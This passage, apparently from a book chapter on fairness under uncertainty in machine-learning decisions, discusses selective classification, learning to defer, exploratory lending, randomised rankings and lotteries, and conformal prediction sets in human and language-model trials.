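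In the breast-cancer example of Bhatt and colleagues, a missed cancer counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. If a woman has cancer with probability $p$, the expected harm is $100p$ from telling her that she is healthy and $1-p$ from reporting a possible cancer. Reporting does less expected harm when $100p>1-p$, so the threshold for reporting is 1/101, or about 0.99%.

### What the rule leaves out

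The rule uses only the average probability, so it treats well-known and poorly known patients alike:

| | Risk according to five models | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known patients | 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.8%, 0.8% | 0.8% | "Healthy" |
| Poorly known patients | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 4% | 0.8% | "Healthy" |

This is correct for a single patient, because the expected loss depends only on the average, but not when the hospital will see many similar patients and can learn from the early ones.

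Suppose 1,000 patients of each kind arrive, and there is a one-in-five chance that the poorly known patients all have a risk of 4%. If the hospital tells everyone they are healthy, the average total harm is 800 for either kind, counting a false alarm as 1. Suppose instead that it sends the first 100 poorly known patients for tests that reveal any cancer. If their risk is 4%, the tests will almost certainly find at least one case, and the hospital can then test the other 900 too. If the tests find nothing, it sends the rest home. The average harm falls from 800 to about 280. Doing the same with the well-known patients raises the harm to 819, because the hospital already knows their risk.

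A hospital that follows the rule patient by patient never runs this experiment, so it stays ignorant, and it is more likely to know little about small groups. As alternatives, researchers have proposed withholding the prediction, passing the case to a person, taking a chance in order to learn, and drawing lots.

### Withholding the prediction

In selective classification, a model withholds its prediction when its confidence is below a set level. Decision theory can set that level. Suppose a doctor's review is always right and costs half as much as a false alarm, while a missed case costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The hospital should then refer everyone with a predicted risk between 0.5% and 50%. These thresholds only work if the model is calibrated. If it is underconfident about one group, it will refer too many of that group's members, and if it is overconfident, it will refer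 too few.

Withholding uncertain predictions usually makes the remaining ones more accurate on average. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that accuracy rises much less for some groups than for others, and falls for some. They used five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. In photographs of celebrities, for example, blond hair is associated with being a woman, so models often fail to recognise blond men.

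| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy for the worst-off group as the model withholds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,599 celebrity photographs | Blond or not | Gender | Falls |
| 11,788 bird photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| 156,848 chest X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest drain or other device | Mixed |
| 448,000 online comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
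| 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On the sentence pairs, withholding half of all predictions raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy for the next group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In the X-ray data, the worst-off group was patients who had fluid around the lung but no chest drain. These are the patients doctors most need to find, since they may not have been treated yet.

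### Why withholding helps some groups more

Jones and colleagues explain the results by how a model's confidence varies within each group. They measure confidence as

$$c=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to its own answer, so $c$ is 0 when the model is fifty-fifty. Each case then gets a margin, which is $c$ if the answer is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. Withholding removes the cases with margins close to zero, and accuracy afterwards depends on how many confident right answers and confident mistakes are left.

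Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with different averages but the same standard deviation of 1. The model withholds every prediction with a confidence below 1, which corresponds to a probability below 88%.

| Average margin | Accuracy on everyone | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
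| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Withholding uncertain answers raises accuracy by 12 points for the best-served group and 8 points for the middle group. It lowers accuracy for the last group because most of that group's confident answers are mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, accuracy rises steadily if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below 50%, as it did for blond men.

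They also compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but withholds answers without regard to group. The real models did worse for the worst-off group than their imaginary counterparts on all five datasets.

Jones and colleagues chose these datasets because models were known to fail on them. The groups also depend on the true answer, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction. But *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reports a similar effect between ordinary demographic groups. When a model that predicts medical expenses withheld more predictions, it became more accurate for women, who were the majority, and less accurate for men.

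Cooper and colleagues had a more encouraging result. When they withheld unstable predictions, the error rates of most groups became nearly equal. They measured disagreement between retrained models rather than the confidence of one model, but this probably doesn't fully explain the better result. Jones and colleagues also tried a measure based on disagreement, between random variants of a network, and the worst-off groups fared no better. The shortcuts may matter more, because retrained models that all learn the same shortcut will agree on the same mistake.

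### Fairer ways to withhold

Jones and colleagues propose reducing the accuracy gap before withholding any predictions. They trained models with GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the largest errors. Withholding then improved accuracy for the worst-off group on every dataset, at about the same rate as in the imaginary comparison, though small shortfalls remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method requires data on each person's group during training, and it does not always work, as Mehta and colleagues' mixed results on medical images showed.

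Other methods directly balance how often the model withholds predictions from each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that such methods usually consider only broad groups, and that confidence thresholds disproportionately exclude small subgroups. It proposes withholding a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. If thousands of records show that about half of a subgroup repays, neither "will repay" nor "won't repay" fits all its members, so the model gives no answer. Ten records would rarely be enough to reject either answer, so the model still makes predictions for a very small subgroup. This stops the model from excluding people because their subgroup is small, but some of them get predictions based on very little evidence.

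### Passing the case to a person

When a prediction is withheld, somebody still has to decide. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the decision-maker doesn't see the uncertain prediction and decides unaided. Whether this helps depends on how good that person's decisions are, which a confidence threshold doesn't account for.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, which takes the person into account. The model learns both what to predict and when to pass a case on, by minimising

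$$\sum_i\Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,m_i)+s_i\,\ell(y_i,d_i)+s_i\gamma\Bigr],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the model passes on case $i$ and 0 if it decides, $m_i$ and $d_i$ are the model's and the person's predictions, $\ell$ is the cost of a wrong prediction, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each referral. If the person made equally costly errors on every case, this would reduce to ordinary selective classification. Real people don't. Madras and colleagues give the example of a rare, unpigmented type of melanoma that a model detects badly. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

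The same applies when a doctor is less accurate, or more prejudiced, about one group. Suppose these are the error rates on cases that the model is unsure about:

| Who decides | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| The doctor | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Whoever makes fewer errors about the group | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

Sending every uncertain case to the doctor harms group B. Choosing the better decision-maker for each group gives the fewest errors, but the gap between the groups is still twice as large as when the model decides everything, because only group A benefits from the doctor's skill. Madras and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates, calculated on the final decisions of the model and the person together.

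Experiments tested learning to defer on COMPAS and on a dataset of health insurance records, with three types of decision-maker. One was more accurate than the model, one was strongly biased, and one was unreliable about younger defendants or male patients. In each case, learning to defer gave better results than a model that ignored who would decide the cases it passed on. With the unreliable decision-maker, the best combination of model and decision-maker was more accurate than either alone, and the model passed on fewer of the cases that the decision-maker handled badly. The most accurate combinations also had the highest accuracy for their worst-off subgroup.

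Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers, however, by training a second classifier and giving it information that the model lacked. For COMPAS, this was whether the defendant went on to commit a violent offence, which is part of the outcome the model was predicting and which no judge could know in advance. The results show that the method can exploit differences in skill when it has good records of them. A hospital would first have to measure its doctors' errors for each group, and those error rates may change once doctors see only the difficult cases.

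### Who has to wait?

A review burdens the person even when it leads to the right decision. If a bank refers 10% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B for a two-week review, those from group B are three times as likely to have to wait. Some will lose the house they wanted to buy. Reviewers may also ask for documents that other applicants don't have to provide, and may find faults that would have gone unnoticed in a file they didn't review.

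The group's error rate doesn't reflect any of this. The penalty $\gamma$ in the formula applies to the total number of referrals, regardless of group, so 40 referrals from one group count the same as 20 from each. Equalising referral rates isn't a simple solution, because with the biased decision-maker, the model improved fairness partly by referring the two groups at different rates.

Extra scrutiny can also help a person. A loan officer could ask Ana, from the earlier loan example, about her history of rent payments. A bank therefore has to report errors, waiting times and document requests by group to show whether its reviews help the people it refers for them.

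### The applicants nobody hears from again

A lender is more likely to discover a mistaken approval than a mistaken refusal. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants it thinks are at least 80% likely to repay. If it believes that 85% of seasonal workers repay when only 75% do, it lends to them, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate. If it believes that 75% repay when 85% do, it refuses them all and never finds out. Because of this selective labels problem, a few chance defaults early on can keep a small group from getting credit for years.

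Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that a lender should not assume that everyone it refused would have defaulted. They distinguish six kinds of uncertainty, arranged by the stage at which each enters a decision system:

| Kind of uncertainty | What it means for a lender | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Desired state | Which existing inequalities should lending correct? | Discuss the aims with those affected |
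| Representation | How far do the data differ from the population? | Collect more data or reweight them |
| Measurement | How well do the recorded features capture what matters? | Improve the records |
| Model | Would another model make better decisions? | Test the current threshold |
| Prediction | How precise is the estimate for this applicant? | Explore where it is imprecise |
| Feedback | Would refused applicants have repaid? | Lend to some, or estimate the missing outcomes |

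The first row involves a question that more data cannot answer. If discrimination at work lowers women's pay, women may really be riskier borrowers, and a bank still has to decide whether it should act on that difference. The terms in the list are also unsettled. Lee and colleagues call measurement uncertainty epistemic because a lender could find better features, whereas Bhatt and colleagues class it as aleatoric.

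### Lending in order to learn

Lee and colleagues propose approving more applicants where predictions are uncertain. In one version, the lender approves anyone for whom

$$\hat p+\Delta>\text{threshold},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of repayment and $\Delta$ is half the width of its confidence interval. With a threshold of 80%, an applicant at 76% ± 2 points is refused and one at 76% ± 10 points gets the loan. The rule doesn't mention race or sex. It still tends to help groups with few past borrowers, because their intervals are wider, and its effect fades as the bank learns about them. Lee and colleagues consider this different from affirmative action.

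They tested related policies on invented loan applicants, since only invented data include whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The simulated lender knew every outcome in the first quarter and afterwards saw only the outcomes of loans it made. Under three of the policies, it decided the clear cases as usual and set aside a small share of each quarter's applicants for exploration. It chose among the uncertain applicants either at random, with a preference for those more likely to repay, or at random among those whose confidence interval included the threshold. A fourth policy didn't explore, but trained the model on estimated outcomes for refused applicants as well as real ones for approved applicants.

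No policy was best in every condition. Favouring applicants who were more likely to repay was the most profitable policy in nearly every condition. This policy and the one based on confidence intervals also produced smaller and less variable gaps in approval rates than never exploring. Training on estimated outcomes did well when the repayment records were biased, but it was the worst policy for fairness when biased measurements replaced applicants' true incomes. Large gaps remained under every policy when the recorded features interacted with group membership.

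The paper is inconsistent about how much profit the lender lost by being fairer. According to the main text, training on estimated outcomes improves fairness at little or no cost in profit, but in the appendix that policy is consistently the least profitable. One reason may be that the published training formula adds the expected profit of each refused loan to the model's score, so the model can raise its score by predicting higher repayment for people it refuses. The appendix also applies the simulated disadvantage to the group that the main text calls the advantaged majority, which makes it hard to tell who gained.

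Exploration itself has more basic limits. It can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't make a thin credit file more informative. It also doesn't help when the type of model is wrong, because a model that misjudges all seasonal workers may still give them narrow confidence intervals, and the policy would then never try lending to them. Borrowers in the experiment also bear some of its risk, since defaulting leaves them with debts and a damaged credit record.

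### Is it legal to experiment on applicants?

Lee and colleagues raise legal doubts about their own approach. Random exploration can give two applicants with identical files different decisions, which may breach European non-discrimination law, depending on whom a court compares. It can also lead a bank to refuse someone the model expects to repay. A policy that is fairer to the group in the long run doesn't remove the bank's liability to an individual it treated worse. American regulators have traditionally examined which inputs a model uses, but that reveals little about a system that can make different decisions from the same inputs.

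The benefits may also come too late. In an earlier simulation that Lee and colleagues cite, random policies overtook the fixed one only after about 50 rounds of decisions. Customers may object, since people consider some random procedures less fair than others, partly depending on how familiar the procedures are. Lee and colleagues think exploration could be unjustifiable or even illegal in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. That concern applies to their own example, lending, and they don't claim that their methods meet any legal requirement.

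The doubts about randomness apply less to the version that adds $\Delta$ to each prediction. That rule involves no chance, so two identical files submitted on the same day get the same answer. But a bank using it would have to explain why it refused one applicant and approved another with the same predicted probability. It could reply that it had far more evidence about the applicant it refused.

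### Ranking people by chance

Some decisions require comparing people, such as choosing which candidates to interview for a few jobs. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that always ranking one candidate above another is unfair when the evidence barely separates them. They propose that if candidate A has probability $\rho$ of being at least as good as candidate B, A should rank no lower than B at least that often.

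To rank candidates fairly when their merit is uncertain, an employer describes each candidate's merit by a probability distribution, draws one value from each and ranks the candidates by those values. Suppose A's merit is estimated at 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and B's at 68 with a standard deviation of 15. If the errors are normal and independent, there is a 55% chance that A is better. An ordinary ranking always puts A first, but a fair one puts B first 45% of the time. Employers can also choose a weaker standard. Singh and colleagues call a ranking $\phi$-fair if each candidate's probability of reaching the top $k$ places is at least $\phi$ times their probability of deserving to be there. With $\phi = 0.5$, B would come first at least 22.5% of the time.

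They tested the idea on film recommendations, where it lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point. They also built a system that recommended papers to people attending a computer science conference in 2020. Of the 461 people who used it, 213 saw an ordinary ranking and 248 a randomised one. Randomising roughly halved the number of papers that hardly anyone saw. Differences in how much people used the recommendations were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real drop in use. People with the ordinary ranking read 3.7 abstracts on average, while those with the randomised one read 2.7. Neither test involved demographic groups or high-stakes decisions.

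### Who should pay for the employer's ignorance?

Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect on minorities with a job site that recommends one candidate. One majority candidate is known to have a merit of 1. Of ten minority candidates, one is very slightly better than that and the rest have a merit of 0, but the site can't identify the better one. A site that maximises expected merit always recommends the majority candidate and loses almost nothing by ignoring the minority. A fair site never recommends him, because he is certainly not the best. It picks one of the ten minority candidates at random and gets an average merit of only about 0.1.

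The fair site therefore has a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates, while the other has hardly any. Singh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the employer's ignorance now hurts the employer as well as the candidates, though they haven't proved that fairness always strengthens this incentive. The example also shows how demanding the principle is. It depends only on who is better, not by how much, so the site passes over a candidate it knows to be excellent and makes a useless recommendation nine times out of ten.

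Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend a gentler lottery, in which stronger claims raise a person's chances without reducing everyone else's to zero. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a scarce good based on need, desert or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery respects both claims, since a chance of getting the kidney is the next best thing to getting it. Broome adds that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance.

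In the simplest version, each person's chance of being drawn is proportional to the strength of her claim. If the job site used expected merit as the claim, the majority candidate would have about a 50% chance and each minority candidate about 5%. The average merit would be about 0.55 instead of 0.1.

### What does a lottery cost?

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Jain and colleagues adapt his objection to two patients who need the same treatment, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. If the patient with the 1% chance wins the draw, the other has a serious complaint. In response, Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. With 100 places, an organisation might give 50 to the strongest candidates and draw lots for the other 50 among the next 100. In simulations with several organisations, the share of people whom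 every organisation rejected fell by more than 20% under a partial lottery that lowered the average quality of those chosen by 2%.

Jain and colleagues also used 2003 records of unemployed people in Switzerland. The task was to help the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. To base a lottery on model disagreement, they trained 11 models on different samples and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. They filled the remaining places by lottery among people whom some but not all of the models put there, with a higher chance for those chosen by more models. The table compares this lottery with one among people close to the cut-off.

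| Type of model | Places filled by lot | Correct choices, no lottery | Lottery based on disagreement | Lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, a lottery could fill nearly a third of the places and lose only two correct choices in a thousand. The model's exact ranking of these people therefore had little value. Jain and colleagues conclude that the accuracy an organisation appears to give up may sometimes be an illusion. Disagreement was also a better guide than closeness to the cut-off for finding where a lottery would lose little accuracy. A third lottery, among people unlike those in the training data, lost slightly more accuracy than the one near the cut-off, even though it filled only 1% to 3% of the places.

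They did not report how any of these lotteries affected women, immigrants or other groups. A weighted lottery can carry over a model's mistakes. If the model underestimates a group's claims, members of that group will get worse odds, though they still have some chance, which a fixed cut-off might deny them. Singh and colleagues accept that their ranking method has the same problem, since it is only as fair as the distributions of merit that go into it, but they reply that an employer has to state those distributions openly, so others can challenge them.

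### When is a lottery appropriate?

A lottery seems harder to accept when it happens only once. If two equal candidates compete for many short contracts, coin flips will give each of them about half, but if there is only one permanent job, the loser gets nothing and can't check whether anyone really flipped a coin. Singh and colleagues concede that this outcome is unequal, but point out that the alternative is often no better. Choosing a candidate with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to random, although the rule is easier to defend.

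Human decision-makers already disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. Jain and colleagues argue that this inconsistency isn't an adequate source of randomness, because prejudice often concentrates bad decisions on the same groups instead of spreading chances according to people's claims.

The lottery proposal excludes criminal justice. A defendant is entitled to a judgment on her own case, and there is no scarce good that would require comparing her with others. The same reasoning limits lotteries elsewhere. A bank that can afford to lend to every reliable applicant doesn't need a lottery, and a hospital with enough appointments should test every woman above its threshold. Lotteries are better suited to jobs, training places and donated organs, where some people with good claims will go without, no matter what the model predicts.

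## Do equally reliable prediction sets lead to equally good decisions?

When a model's prediction about someone is uncertain, it can output a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, instead of withholding its prediction. A longer set indicates more uncertainty. For example, a doctor who photographs a rash might see "eczema or psoriasis" on her screen and decide between them herself. The coverage of a model's sets is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. Conformal prediction builds sets with a chosen coverage, such as 90%, from almost any classifier.

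### How conformal prediction works

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. It needs held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. Suppose a hospital has nine such cases and wants 80% coverage.

1. It scores each held-out case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means the model was far off.
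2. It sorts the scores. Say they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. It takes the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $n$ is the number of held-out cases and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%.

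If the model gives a patient a 50% probability of eczema, 35% of psoriasis, 10% of melanoma and 5% of ringworm, her set contains eczema and psoriasis. If it gives another patient a 90% probability of eczema, that patient's set contains only eczema.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will usually need larger sets.

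The guarantee holds on average over many patients and many possible samples of held-out cases. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe it as personalised. No method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient without strong assumptions about the data. A prediction set also doesn't show how likely each of its items is, or what it leaves out. The doctor in the example never sees the 10% chance of melanoma, even though a threshold of about 1% made sense in the earlier breast-cancer example.

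### What a 90% guarantee can hide

Suppose three-quarters of a hospital's patients belong to group A and the rest to group B, and each patient's prediction set consists of the model's top few diagnoses. The table shows how often the set includes the correct diagnosis.

| Diagnoses in the set | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 84% | 94% |
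| 4 | 98% | 90% | 96% |

If the hospital calibrates on both groups together, it lists two diagnoses for each patient and reaches 90% coverage overall. But the set omits the patient's illness for 25% of group B, compared with 5% of group A. The hospital could instead run the procedure separately on each group's held-out cases. Patients in group A would then get one diagnosis and patients in group B four, with 90% coverage in both groups.

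Someone with no medical knowledge who picked at random from the shared sets would be right for 47.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. With the group-wise sets, those figures would be 90% and 22.5%. Doctors have medical knowledge, but a set of four still leaves them more work than a set of one.

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equal coverage as a standard of fairness and showed how to achieve it by calibrating each group separately. In their example, they predicted how much medical care 15,656 Americans used. The outcome is a number, so each person gets an interval instead of a set of labels. With one calibration for everyone and a target of 90%, coverage was 92% for non-white people and 87% for white people. Separate calibration brought both to about 90% and made the average interval 6% shorter for non-white people and 8% longer for white people,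 whose use of care was harder to predict in these data.

Romano and colleagues also tried a method that adapts the interval's width to each person. It came close to equal coverage, at 90.5% and 89.4%, even when they calibrated it on everyone together. A better score can therefore remove much of a coverage gap without dividing the data by group.

Dividing the data by group is difficult when a group is small. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine held-out cases per group, because with fewer the procedure has to list every possible answer. Even with nine, the guarantee holds only on average. There is a 13% chance that the hospital draws nine cases so easy that the group's real coverage is below 80%.

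### Six hundred people and three tasks

Equal coverage is a form of procedural fairness, which concerns how a system treats people. Substantive fairness concerns the results, such as whether a doctor's diagnoses improve equally for both groups. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier trial in which people made more accurate choices with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. But the benefit varied between groups, and accuracy fell for some.

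Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested whether equal coverage makes this better or worse. They predicted that it would make it worse, because group-wise calibration lengthens the sets of the group that the model already finds difficult. They registered the prediction in advance and ran randomised trials with 600 online participants, 200 for each of three tasks:

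- In the photograph task, participants saw a picture of a person for one second and chose one of 20 occupations. The groups were age groups.
- In the biography task, they read a short text and chose one of ten occupations. The groups were women and men.
- In the speech task, they heard an actor say a short phrase and chose one of eight emotions. The groups were again women and men.

The groups describe the people in the photographs, texts and recordings, not the participants.

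In each task, 50 participants got no help, 50 got sets calibrated on everyone, and 50 got sets calibrated for each group. The other 50 got "average-k" sets, which contain every label above a fixed probability, chosen to give the sets a certain average size. All three kinds of set aimed for 90% coverage. Everyone answered 20 practice questions and 50 scored ones, saw the right answer after each, and earned a penny for each scored question they got right.

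### Measuring unequal benefit

Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit of the sets with odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. For a group $a$ and a kind of set $t$, the odds ratio compares the odds with and without help, and the measure of unfairness compares the odds ratios of two groups:

$$\text{OR}_{t,a}=\frac{p_{t,a}/(1-p_{t,a})}{p_{0,a}/(1-p_{0,a})},\qquad \text{unequal benefit}_t=\max_{a,b}\frac{\text{OR}_{t,a}}{\text{OR}_{t,b}},$$

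where $p_{t,a}$ is the probability of a right answer with the sets and $p_{0,a}$ the probability without them. Suppose help raises accuracy from 50% to 60% for one group and from 50% to 55% for another. The odds ratios are 1.5 and 1.22, so the unequal benefit is 1.23. A value of 1 means that both groups gained equally. Cresswell and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a regression that allows for differences in difficulty between questions and for each participant answering many of them.

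Comparing groups by odds can give a different result from comparing them by percentage points. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% for one group and from 80% to 90% for another, both gain ten points, but the unequal benefit is 1.5. Cresswell and colleagues also compared accuracy gains in percentage points, and group-wise sets did worst on that measure too.

| Task | Kind of set | Coverage gap (points) | Set-size gap (labels) | Unequal benefit |
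|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Calibrated on everyone | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Calibrated by group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Calibrated on everyone | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Calibrated by group | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Speech | Calibrated on everyone | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Calibrated by group | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
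| | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, group-wise calibration reduced the coverage gap but made the benefit more unequal between groups. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 to 0.91, so participants did slightly worse with the group-wise sets than with no help. For recordings of men it fell from 1.36 to 1.12, while for recordings of women it rose from 1.34 to 1.43. In the biography task, the group that benefited more also changed, which the measure of unequal benefit does not show. The shared sets helped more with men's biographies (1.63, against 1.46 for women's), while the group-wise sets helped more with women's (1.91, against 1.44 for men's).

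Some of these figures are imprecise. Only two of the twelve odds ratios for photographs were statistically significant at the 5% level. Older people appeared in 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, so each condition produced only about 160 answers about them. Cresswell and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the unequal benefit. They measure this as the largest ratio between any two groups, which can't fall below 1 and which chance alone tends to push up, especially with four groups. They rely on the agreement between the three tasks, which is reasonable, but all three results would point the predicted way one time in eight even if group-wise calibration made no difference.

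The participants were not doctors or recruiters, either. More than half were in their twenties, and a mistake cost them a penny. Hullman and colleagues add that accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some do far more harm than others, as in the breast-cancer example.

### Would equal set sizes be fairer?

Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving each group the same average set size or the same share of sets with only one label. When they compared the groups that gained most and least from each kind of set, differences in benefit were associated with differences in set size but not in coverage.

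However, none of their conditions deliberately equalised set sizes between groups, and two of the results don't fit the advice well. The average-k sets for biographies differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but their unequal benefit of 1.34 was the highest in that task. For photographs, average-k had a wider size gap than the shared sets but a less unequal benefit. The trials are good evidence that a large gap in set size is a warning sign, but they don't show that closing the gap makes the benefits equal.

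Equal set sizes, like equal uncertainty, are easy to reach in ways that help nobody. In the earlier hospital example, giving every patient four diagnoses would change the group-wise sets only by lengthening the lists in group A.

Romano and colleagues anticipated the complaint that unequal interval lengths are unfair. They replied that a longer interval shows how little the model can tell about a group, and that hiding this would remove a reason to collect better data or find more informative features. In their view, truly fair treatment would mean both equal coverage and equal length. Their reply is convincing for a hospital manager who can pay for better data, but less helpful to a doctor who must soon decide between four possible diagnoses.

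### Calibrating by answer instead of by group

Cresswell and Belbahri, two of the four researchers from the trials, joined a new team to look for sets that are useful and similar in size across groups (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Procedure*). The team's preferred method sorts the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and calibrates a threshold for each cluster. "Tennis player" might be easy to recognise in a photograph and "salesperson" hard, so the two would get different thresholds. Each threshold is the same for every demographic group.

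Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how far the average set size can differ between groups $a$ and $b$. Write $r_{y,a}$ for the average set size in group $a$ when the right answer is $y$, and $\mu_{k,a}$ for the average when the right answer is in cluster $k$. Then

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_k\Bigl(\max_{y\in k}r_{y,a}-\min_{y\in k}r_{y,a}\Bigr)}_{\text{within clusters}}+\underbrace{\max_k\mu_{k,a}-\min_k\mu_{k,a}}_{\text{between clusters}}+\underbrace{\Bigl|\sum_y P(Y=y\mid A=b)\,(r_{y,a}-r_{y,b})\Bigr|}_{\text{same answer, different groups}}.$$

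With a single cluster, the part between clusters is zero, but the part within clusters can be large because easy and hard answers share a threshold. Giving every answer its own cluster removes the part within clusters, but rare answers then have unstable thresholds because they have few held-out cases. The last part compares people from different groups who have the same right answer. Calibrating by group can increase this part because it applies different thresholds to identical scores.

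Clustering does not necessarily lower the bound. Suppose that, in both groups, prediction sets contain one label for an easy answer and three for a hard one. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B have the easy answer, the average set sizes are 1.4 and 2.0, a gap of 0.6. The bound is 2 with one cluster, because set sizes differ by 2 within it, and still 2 with two clusters, because set sizes then differ by 2 between them. Clustering therefore helps only if it brings the set sizes closer together, and that has to be tested on data. In ten random splits of the biography and speech data, the average gap was smallest with two clusters and much larger with one.

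### Language models in place of people

Testing many methods on people is expensive, so Liu and colleagues gave the three tasks to language models, with and without the sets. They added a fourth task, predicting which of ten brackets an American's income falls into, with people grouped by race. The table gives the unequal benefit as a percentage, so 26 means a ratio of 1.26. The last column shows backward conformal prediction, which limits set size and lets coverage vary. Its average set sizes differed by at most 0.06 labels between groups.

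| Task | People: shared sets | People: by group | Models: shared sets | Models: by group | Models: clustered by answer | Models: limited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26 | 51 | 9.0 | 37.7 | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Biographies | 12 | 33 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Speech | 1 | 28 | 10.5 | 79.2 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| Income | – | – | 19.4 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 19.7 |

On the three tasks given to both language models and people, group-wise sets were less fair than shared ones in both cases. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can stand in for people when the aim is to rank methods.

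This agreement depends on a change to the analysis, which weakens it as evidence. When Liu and colleagues used the regression from the human trials on the biography task, the order was reversed, with 27.4% for shared sets and 9.9% for group-wise ones. They then added a variable for how often the model chose an answer from the set, partly because the original result did not match the human one. How often a model does this depends on the set it was given, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. The results barely changed when they let the variable's influence differ between groups, but that check still included the variable.

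The difference between 6.9% and 8.1% is also very small. Averaged over 1,000 random resamples of the data, the figures were 9.0% and 9.7%, each with a reported standard error of 0.22. If that is the standard error of the average, as it appears to be, the result varies by about 7 percentage points between resamples, ten times the difference between the two methods. The choice of language model changes the figures even more. With Llama-3.2-3B instead of GPT-4o-mini, the biography figures were 50% and 66%.

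For the income results, the published instructions include the person's race only when they also include a prediction set. Some of the apparent benefit or harm of the sets may therefore come from including race.

Liu and colleagues present the language models as a cheap first test that doesn't replace human trials. The models' 60,000 answers about biographies cost 82 cents, while the participants in the human trials cost 1,500 pounds. But the models answered each question with no memory of earlier ones, whereas people saw the right answer after each question and could learn when to trust the sets. A result from the models is a reason to run a trial with people, but a hospital can't use it to predict how its doctors will respond.

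### Equal benefit can mean little benefit

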